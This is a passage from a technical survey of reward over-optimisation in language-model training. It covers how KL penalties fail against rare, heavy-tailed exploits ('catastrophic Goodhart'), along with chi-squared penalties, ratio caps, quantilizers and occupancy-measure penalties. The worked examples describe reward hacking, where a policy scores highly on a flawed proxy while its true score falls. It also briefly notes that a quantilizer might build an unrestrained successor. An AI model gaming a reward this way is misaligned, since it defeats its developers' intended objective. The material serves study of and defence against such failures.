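| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Kept, with resets | Stops the KL term from outweighing the reward | Ackermann and colleagues |

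*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that Yu and colleagues (2025) removed the KL penalty because they saw no need to suppress a large divergence from the reference policy when it improves reasoning. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a flawed proxy but doesn't correct the proxy.

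The mathematics results above support dropping the penalty when the reward is a reliable check, and keeping some safeguard when it is a learned judge. But a rule can be an imperfect proxy too. In the same experiments, models without a penalty concentrated on an easy bonus for correct formatting and solved fewer problems. On a harder set of problems, accuracy on the most difficult group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose slightly. Gradient regularisation prevented this decline, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty on these problems.

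Other recipes keep the term but make it weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common coefficient for training on verifiable rewards and treats 1 as a stress test. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns 0, the optimal policy under a coefficient of 0.04 multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The same applies to an incorrect answer that the checker accepts. This estimate is rough because GRPO often rescales its rewards, but it suggests that the length of training limits the policy in such runs more than the penalty does.

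A stronger penalty could also prevent a model from learning correct answers that the reference rarely gives. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested this on problems that models failed to learn even though they sometimes answered them correctly. Removing the KL penalty didn't help, so the penalty was apparently not the main obstacle.

Developers may also keep the KL term for reasons unrelated to proxy errors. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that it can stabilise training on responses from an outdated version of the policy, which is common when separate machines generate responses and update the weights. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO failed without a KL term when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, and its errors increased as training went on. But those models were trained from scratch and had no trusted reference, so the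 penalty measured their distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch. Such a penalty discourages large changes at each step but doesn't limit the total distance, so a model can still reach an exploit through many small steps.

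## Rare extreme rewards that defeat the KL penalty

If an exploit's reward is large enough, a policy can raise its average proxy reward by using the exploit very rarely, and the KL penalty for such a rare change is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their average true score need not rise at all. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

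### Twenty points for almost no divergence

Suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds any number $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^2$. The average reward is then 2. Rewards above 1,000 occur with probability one in a million and average 2,000.

Now raise the probability of exceeding 1,000 to 1%, and leave the relative probabilities within each group (above and below 1,000) as they were. The average reward rises by about $0.01\times 2{,}000=20$, and the KL divergence is

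$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy can get the same gain for less. Rewards above 1,000,000 have a probability of one in a trillion and average 2,000,000. Raising that probability to 0.001% again adds about 20 points, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. (The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases.)

A larger penalty coefficient doesn't solve the problem. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ the penalty for the first policy is 82 points, so it isn't worth adopting, but the penalty for the second is 0.15. For any $\lambda$, a high enough threshold makes the penalty negligible, so the penalised objective has no maximum. A hard limit on the KL divergence fails in the same way unless the limit is zero.

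### How the construction works

Write $\bar F(t)$ for the probability that the reward exceeds $t$ under the reference policy. The proof by Kwa and colleagues builds the new policy as follows:

1. Shift the rewards so that their reference average is zero. Choose the average reward $c$ that the new policy should reach, and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$.
2. Multiply the probability of every outcome above $t$ by the same factor, so that together they have probability $c/t$. Scale the other outcomes down to $1-c/t$.
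3. Outcomes above $t$ have an average reward of more than $t$, so they contribute at least $(c/t)\times t=c$. The contribution of the other outcomes goes to zero as $t$ grows.
4. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\ln\big(1/\bar F(t)\big)$.
5. For a heavy-tailed reward, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$. The divergence therefore goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the average reward stays at $c$ or above.

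Only step 5 needs a heavy tail. The table applies the two changes from the example to rewards with different tails.

| Probability of exceeding $t$ | Exceeding 1,000 raised to 1% | Exceeding 1,000,000 raised to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ | Gain 20, KL 0.082 | Gain 20, KL 0.00015 |
| $e^{-t}$ | Gain 10, KL 9.9 | Gain 10, KL 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Gain 10, KL 5,000 | Gain 10, KL 5,000,000 |

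Rarer exploits need no less KL divergence for the same gain when the tail is exponential, and far more when it is normal. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the possible gain from any light-tailed reward goes to zero as the divergence does, which the earlier KL inequality implies.

Because the reward depends only on the finished text, they can apply the construction to a language model by reweighting whole responses as in step 2 and then working out the token probabilities that produce those responses. They add that the weakness remains if one computes the KL divergence between occupancy measures.

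"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation fails to improve the true score. If the true score is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference has nearly the same average true score as the reference, however high its proxy reward. The second policy in the example behaves exactly like the reference in about 99,999 responses out of 100,000. But if very low true scores also have a heavy tail, the average true score could fall without limit at almost no divergence.

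### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. Suppose the proxy reward is the true score plus an error that is independent of it under the reference policy. If both are light-tailed and the true score has no upper limit, then the policy that maximises the penalised proxy reward has an average true score that rises without limit as the penalty coefficient goes to zero.

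Independence matters so much because the formula for the best policy has separate factors for the true score and the error. If the two are independent, the error's factor, $\exp(e/\lambda)$, doesn't affect the distribution of true scores, which is the same as it would be under a perfect proxy. For example, if both are normal, with standard deviations of 2 for the true score and 1 for the error, the best policy at $\lambda=1$ raises the average true score by 4 points relative to the reference and the average error by 1 point.

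Under these assumptions there is no over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues found a lot of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the error in real reward models depends on the true score. They also say the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

### Light-tailed errors that still do harm

A proxy can be right on average about both good and bad responses and still fail if its errors vary more on the bad ones. Suppose half the reference's responses are good, with a true score of 1, and half are bad, with a true score of 0. The proxy's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. Only 5.6% of responses with a proxy score above 4 are good.

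For a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $\exp(e/\lambda)$ is $\exp(\sigma^2/2\lambda^2)$. The best policy under a KL penalty therefore has odds of good to bad responses of

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}-\frac{3}{2\lambda^2}\Big).$$

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Share of good responses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |

The share of good responses rises slightly and then collapses, with no heavy tail anywhere.

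In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for best-of-$n$ sampling. When the error is normally distributed but its spread depends on the true score, the highest proxy scores for large enough $n$ come from the responses with the widest errors. If those responses are worse than average, best-of-$n$ then does worse than picking at random. In their simulations, where true scores ranged from about −1.73 to 1.73, the average true score fell by as much as 1.94 from its peak. One failing proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

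There is some evidence that real reward models have this problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports scores for 10,000 responses from each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample to their own theorem. True scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on responses with true scores between −1 and 1. Under strong optimisation, the average true score approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the best responses in that range still have an advantage. The counterexample still holds because the true score no longer rises without limit.

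Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically, extending the analysis by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, which assumed independence. They represent optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold $m$, so their results don't directly describe training with a KL penalty. In their first case the true score and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For large $m$, the average true score is about

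$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

If the true score varies more than the error ($a>b$), as they assume, this factor is always positive, so the true score keeps rising as the threshold rises. Without that assumption, the true score may fall. For example, when $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the factor is −0.25, so the true score falls as the threshold rises.

In their second case, the true score is exponential with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true score is low. The average true score then falls towards 0, its minimum. If the error were independent of the true score, the average would only return to its ordinary value of 1, as Kwa and colleagues prove for a similar setting. The fall towards 0 is also faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer, even among heavy-tailed errors.

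### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's rewards for random tokens were approximately normal, and so were Starling's rewards for Llama's texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's texts, because random tokens are a poor substitute for a real reference policy.

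Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary average was about −0.33. The natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about

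$$0.01\,(\ln 0.01+1{,}339.7)\approx 13.35\text{ nats},$$

and its average reward would rise by only $0.01\times(2.24+0.33)\approx 0.026$. For the same divergence, a policy could return only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses, which would gain far more.

Catastrophic Goodhart requires rewards that are very large compared with their negative log-probability. In the $1/t^2$ example, a reward above a million has a log-probability of about −28. The search found a reward less than 3 points above average, with a log-probability of −1,340. This is good evidence that this particular exploit would not benefit a KL-penalised policy.

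The search gives weaker evidence about the whole tail because it covered only a tiny part of a space that Kwa and colleagues put at more than $10^{2000}$ sequences, and a better search might find something else. They also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, but a heavy-tailed true score and a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel out.

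Tail shape is hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching false positives when estimating it. The paper gives the standard error of a common estimator as about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values above a high threshold and $\xi$ is the shape, which is positive for a heavy tail. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 values, so the standard error is at least about 0.08 when $\xi$ isn't negative. A heavy tail of $1/t^{10}$ has $\xi=0.1$, so with a sample of this size it would be hard to distinguish from an exponential tail, which has $\xi=0$.

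A very rare glitch might not appear in the sample. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of responses can rule out a decline in best-of-$n$ at larger $n$. In their simulations, one heavy-tailed error produced no decline up to $n=512$, although the theory implies that one must eventually occur.

Newer measurements mostly agree with those of Kwa and colleagues. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model, had upper tails close to a truncated normal distribution. It illustrates this with 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in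 the models' training data.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates reward tails for 500 prompts and finds that they range from light to heavy, but these results aren't evidence of catastrophic Goodhart. The paper rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of a rare, enormous reward.

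However, a light tail doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of them, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. One of the six used a Starling 7B reward model. Picking its highest-scoring program out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random.

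### Whether training would find the exploit

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly not appear in a run of a billion samples. Ordinary optimisation also gains much less reward per nat of KL divergence than the construction does. In the $1/t^2$ example, best-of-100 gains about 16 points with a divergence of up to 3.6 nats, while the construction gains 20 points with 0.00015 nats. If training did sample a reward of a million, anyone who checked the logs for outliers would notice it.

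Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the KL divergence and the proxy reward would both grow very large, in which case the true score might rise too. They are more worried about a fixed limit on the divergence, because making an exploit more extreme adds so little divergence. In the example, a policy whose proxy reward exceeds 1,000 in 1% of responses could instead exceed 1,000,000 just as often. Its gain would rise from 20 to about 20,000, while its divergence would rise only from 0.082 to 0.22 nats. An optimiser close to its limit could therefore gain more proxy reward by giving up some ordinary quality to make room for a more extreme exploit.

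Training finds an exploit much more easily when small steps lead to it. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with a reward model's score as the true objective. The proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The program adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more often than normal. Later its answers were full of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Because this exploit was easy to discover and to notice, the experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail with heavy-tailed rewards, but not that training finds rare, hidden exploits.

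Zhang and colleagues made the proxy's extreme rewards far larger without changing how it ranked responses, by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With the original rewards, the proxy score and the stronger model's score didn't diverge in this way.

The tail may not be the only cause of the collapse. The experiment kept the coefficient at 1 while raising the reward to the eighth power, which turns a reward of 2 into 256, so the penalty also became much weaker relative to the reward. Still, penalties that weight large probability ratios more heavily avoided the collapse at the same coefficient.

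### Bounded and clipped rewards

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. If every reward above 1,000 in the $1/t^2$ example counts as 1,000, the first policy gains 10 points instead of 20, and the second gains 0.01. A bounded reward is never heavy-tailed, and by the earlier bound from Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain.

The limit has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and then subtracts the KL divergence. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy can improve only by reducing its divergence. The policies that score best on this objective are close to the reference apart from very rare, extreme exploits, and their true score is no better than the reference's.

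Clipping can also make the proxy worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose true objective, profit, is itself heavy-tailed. If its reward is clipped at some maximum gain or loss, the agent has no more reason to avoid a loss ten times the limit than a loss at the limit. By contrast, programs that learn Atari games have long used score changes clipped to between −1 and 1.

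Gui and colleagues stress that best-of-$n$ depends only on how the proxy ranks the responses. Compressing the rewards therefore makes no difference if it preserves their order, and best-of-$n$ will still select a bad response that the proxy ranks first.

Bounding the reward does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation either. With rewards clipped at 1,000 in the $1/t^2$ example and $\lambda=50$, the best policy earns the maximum reward in about 89% of its responses, compared with one in a million under the reference. If those responses are exploits with a true score of zero, the policy is useless most of the time, even though its reward is bounded and its KL divergence is finite.

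## Chi-squared penalties, likelihood-ratio caps and distance between visited states

A KL penalty can fail to prevent a rare exploit with an enormous reward because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and reference policies. Designers can instead use chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself, or cap the ratio. In tasks with many steps, they can compare how often the two policies reach each state as well as how they act there.

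### How a chi-squared penalty treats a rare output

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the KL penalty for an output rises linearly with the log-ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially. An output that becomes 100 times as likely counts as about 4.6 in the KL average and about 100 in the chi-squared average. If it becomes 10,000 times as likely, it counts as about 9.2 and 10,000.

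The best policy changes accordingly. Under a penalty of $\lambda\chi^2$, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = 1+\frac{\hat R(y)-\bar R}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar R$ is the reference's average proxy score. (If this is negative for some output, the best policy never produces it, and the other ratios shift to compensate.) The ratio is linear in the proxy reward, whereas under a KL penalty it is exponential.

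Take the earlier exploit, with a reference probability of 0.0001 and a proxy score of 100 when everything else scores 0:

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Exploit's share under KL | Exploit's share under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.035% |
| 10 | 69% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 10% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable row by row, because units of chi-squared divergence and KL aren't equivalent, so how quickly each column changes matters more. Dividing the coefficient by four turns an occasional exploit into a constant one under KL, but under chi-squared it roughly triples the exploit's very small share. A designer who has to choose the coefficient without seeing the true score therefore has far more room for error with chi-squared.

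But the formula contains only the proxy score, so it limits an excellent answer as much as an exploit with the same score. A policy that always gives one output, whose reference probability is $p$, has a chi-squared divergence of $1/p-1$ and a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. For an answer that the reference gives 10% of the time, these are 9 and 2.3. For an answer it gives once in a million times, they are 999,999 and 13.8. A chi-squared penalty is therefore most useful when the reference already does what the designers want fairly often.

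### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $r$-correlated if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward, measured over states and actions in proportion to how often the reference policy visits them. The definition does not limit how far the two rewards can differ in states that the reference never reaches.

Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference, and let $\chi^2$ be the divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference. If the new policy never does anything that the reference never does, then

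$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Call them $\hat Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward.
2. Subtract from the proxy the part that the true reward predicts, leaving $\hat Z-rZ$. Its variance under the reference is $1-r^2$.
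3. Apply the earlier chi-squared inequality to this remainder. Its average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

With $r=0.8$, the square root of $1-r^2$ is 0.6. A policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 1 must gain at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations of true reward. If the same proxy gain comes at a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

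The theorem leads to the objective

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\hat R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Unlike most penalties, this one has a coefficient derived from the theory. The reference scores zero on the lower bound, so the policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the reference, and therefore can't be reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

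The bound may not guarantee an improvement, though. By the same inequality, the proxy gain in standard deviations is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of this maximum, which is 60% at $r=0.8$, 87% at $r=0.5$ and 95% at $r=0.3$. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy would raise both rewards but no policy has a positive lower bound.

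### The guarantee applied to best-of-n

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter bound by working out the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. With $g$ for the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain in the same units is at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for best-of-$n$ sampling, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference and that $r=0.8$. The last column gives the actual gain if the true score and the proxy are jointly normal. Gains are in standard deviations.

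| $n$ | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Tighter bound | True gain, jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | −2.13 | −1.93 | 2.01 |

The guaranteed gain rises and then falls, although the true gain in the benign case keeps rising. Beyond about 20 samples, a designer who knows only the correlation can't rule out a loss. Both bounds reach zero at the same point, where $g=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the tighter bound guarantees larger gains but doesn't certify any additional policies.

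*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. This is partly expected, since only the newer method trains for the worst case. More usefully, its policies also had a higher average reward and varied less over a large range of correlations. In the paper, the designer chooses $r$, and a smaller value gives more caution.

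For a learned reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the mean squared error under the reference is at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance. A reward model with an error of 20% of that variance therefore has a correlation of at least 0.8 with the true reward. But using this bound requires measuring the error against the true reward, and a sample can easily miss a rare exploit, as an earlier section showed.

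Setting the coefficient to $\sigma_{\hat R}$, the value needed in the worst case, would be safe for every positive $r$. But the proxy gain is never more than $\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so in theory no policy could then beat the reference on the penalised objective.

### Tails too heavy for chi-squared

The theorem also needs both standard deviations to be finite. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds any $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^{1.5}$. Its average is 3, but its variance is infinite. Apply the construction from the previous section, which makes only the outcomes above a high threshold more likely:

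| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 30 | 1 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 30 | 0.01 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-11}$ | 30 | 0.0001 |

The gain stays at about 30 while the divergence goes to zero. Chi-squared therefore fails here as KL does, but only with a heavier tail. With the $1/t^2$ tail from the previous section, the same gain always required about the same divergence. For any quantity with finite variance, the gain must go to zero as the divergence does.

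A designer might not notice the problem, because the variance of a finite sample is always finite. Clipping each reward would restore the guarantee for the clipped proxy. A cap on the probability ratio would also give a guarantee, and it requires only that the proxy reward have a finite average under the reference. A cap of 10 would rule out the policies in the table, which make extreme rewards 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million times as likely, and the average proxy reward couldn't exceed 30, however extreme the exploit.

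### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

The same idea applies to algorithms without a separate reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of the preference-learning algorithm DPO. DPO measures how strongly a policy favours a response by $\ln w$, where $w$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces $\ln w$ with $w+\ln w$.

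Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and one response is 2 points better than another according to the data. DPO fits this gap with a difference of 20 in the log-ratios, which multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Under χPO, if the worse response keeps its reference probability, the better one becomes only about 18 times as likely as under the reference.

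The extra $\ln w$ corresponds to keeping some KL penalty alongside the chi-squared one. Under chi-squared alone, the best policy may give several bad responses zero probability even if their rewards differ. DPO relies on probabilities determining rewards, and for these responses they no longer do. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same combination of penalties in a variant of DPO that learns from ratings as well as comparisons.

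Huang and colleagues state their guarantee with a coverage coefficient, the average of $w$ over a policy's own responses, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus one. If an algorithm has no protection against over-optimisation, the amount of data it needs can depend on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could learn. With χPO, it depends only on the coefficient of the policy that the designer wants to match. For example, a good policy might have a coefficient of 10, while a policy that always used an exploit with reference probability $10^{-8}$ would have a coefficient of 100 million. To match the good policy, χPO needs only enough comparisons for a coefficient of 10, whether or not the exploit exists.

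They also prove that combining DPO with ordinary training on the reference's responses, as several earlier papers had proposed, doesn't give this protection for realistic language models. Their own guarantee assumes that each response has a single underlying quality score that explains the raters' choices. They prove that no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular. The guarantee also covers only errors caused by limited data. If raters consistently prefer flattery, the score that explains their choices rewards flattery, and more data won't change that.

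The advantage over KL is less clear when training can collect fresh comparisons. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for a family of divergences. For every divergence in the family, the total shortfall on the penalised true objective grows only like $\ln T$ over $T$ rounds. The choice of divergence affects a constant, which is no larger for the mixed penalty than for KL.

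Researchers have tried other divergences for reasons besides proxy error. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that a model under a KL penalty can still collapse onto a few high-reward patterns, and that most work on alternatives to KL for training with verifiable rewards aims to keep answers diverse. *ARMOR* addresses over-optimisation late in training by mixing in anchor samples, which don't come from the current policy, instead of changing the divergence.

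### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a hard cap on the probability ratio. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

Her design, a quantilizer, sorts the reference's actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of these at random with the reference's relative probabilities. Every action then becomes either $1/q$ times as likely as before or impossible. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the hidden harm of action $a$, it follows that

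$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c].$$

The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or how the harm depends on the proxy.

Suppose a human trader's daily profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20,000 dollars. On one day in 10,000, the trader's actions also do a million dollars of hidden damage to other people, so the average harm is 100 dollars a day. A quantilizer's average daily profit is $20{,}000-10{,}000q$ dollars, and its average daily harm is at most $100/q$ dollars.

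| Fraction $q$ | Average profit | Harm, at most | Profit minus harm, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 200 | 14,800 |
| 0.1 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.01 | 19,900 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 19,990 | 100,000 | −80,010 |

Lowering $q$ below 0.1 adds little profit and a lot of possible harm. An agent that always chose the most profitable action would do a million dollars of damage daily if that action was one of the damaging ones.

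The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* sets out Taylor's other results. For a given cap on the ratio, no strategy earns a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. Best-of-10 sampling also makes no action more than ten times as likely, but it earns the trader's imitator about 18,200 dollars a day, compared with 19,000 for the quantilizer with $q=0.1$. The essay adds that a maximiser that merely subtracts points for unusual actions still tends to settle on one action, so it can still do unlimited harm.

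The guarantee holds only if the hidden effects are harms. If actions can also have large hidden benefits, the quantilizer may lose them. Suppose the trader sometimes gives up a day's profit to report a fault that would have brought down the exchange. Those days have low proxy scores, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ never repeats them. The essay concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a lower bound. But if hidden losses have a known limit, maximising outright may be better.

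Repeated decisions also weaken the cap. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of ten actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. The probability of a harm that requires all ten actions could rise by the same factor, up to a maximum of 1. To keep the original guarantee, the agent has to quantilize over whole plans.

### Setting the fraction from the proxy's reliability

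Choosing the trader's best $q$ required knowing the average harm, which a designer usually doesn't know. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposes deriving $q$ from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the proxy's average error in ordinary situations. The designer could estimate this limit from labelled examples kept out of training.

In the simplest version, the average absolute proxy error under the reference is at most $\varepsilon$. The average error under the quantilizer is then at most $\varepsilon/q$. With the trader's profits, the guaranteed true score is $20{,}000-10{,}000q-\varepsilon/q$, which is highest at $q=\sqrt{\varepsilon/10{,}000}$. A more reliable proxy therefore permits stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller $q$. The best $q$ is 0.1 if the error limit is 100 dollars and 0.2 if it is 400 dollars. If the limit is 10,000 dollars or more,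 the agent should imitate the reference.

Gillen's full proposal represents the proxy as a probability distribution over possible true objectives, and the bound limits how improbable the true objective can be under that distribution. The best policy is then often a quantilizer, but it may avoid the highest-scoring options if their estimates are too uncertain.

Getting a trustworthy $\varepsilon$ is the hard part, because a test set can easily contain none of the damaging days. Statistical bounds can allow for this, but they require a limit on how bad a single day can be. Gillen also concedes that the bound gives little information about situations with zero probability under the reference.

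Another concern is that the method greatly limits what the agent can do until its proxy is very good, so developers may be tempted to bypass it. A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximises without restraint. Gillen's best guess is to add attainable utility preservation, described earlier, to penalise large gains in power.

### Why action-level penalties can't guarantee improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem compares occupancy measures, but they also prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give the same guarantee. For any correlation below 1, any standard divergence between action probabilities and any increasing function of that divergence's average, there is a task in which some policy scores better than the reference on the penalised proxy and worse on the true reward.

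A simplified version of their proof uses a system that starts in a state with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1 per step. It can move permanently to another state, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is 1. Other states, where the two rewards agree, keep their overall correlation positive. The reference policy moves with probability 1% per step and the new policy with probability 2%.

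With a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy raises the discounted share of time in the bad state from 50% to 66%, yet the average KL divergence between action probabilities is only 0.0013 nats per step. If the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2% and the discount factor is 0.999, the shares are almost the same but the average divergence falls to 0.00013 nats. Continuing this pattern makes the divergence as small as one likes, so no fixed coefficient is large enough for every case.

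Averaging over steps is part of the problem. Adding up the discounted divergences instead gives about 0.13 nats in both cases. For text, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this sum equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures, because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. Chatbot training is therefore largely unaffected. Most other environments don't have this property, and they expect the difference between the sum and the occupancy-measure divergence to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

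In their glucose simulator, for example, a policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so their actions look similar. But over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which rarely happens under the reference policy.

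### Estimating the distance with a discriminator

Nobody can list how often a policy visits every state in a realistic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy each record came from. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, written $\hat d$.
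3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the current policy's records.
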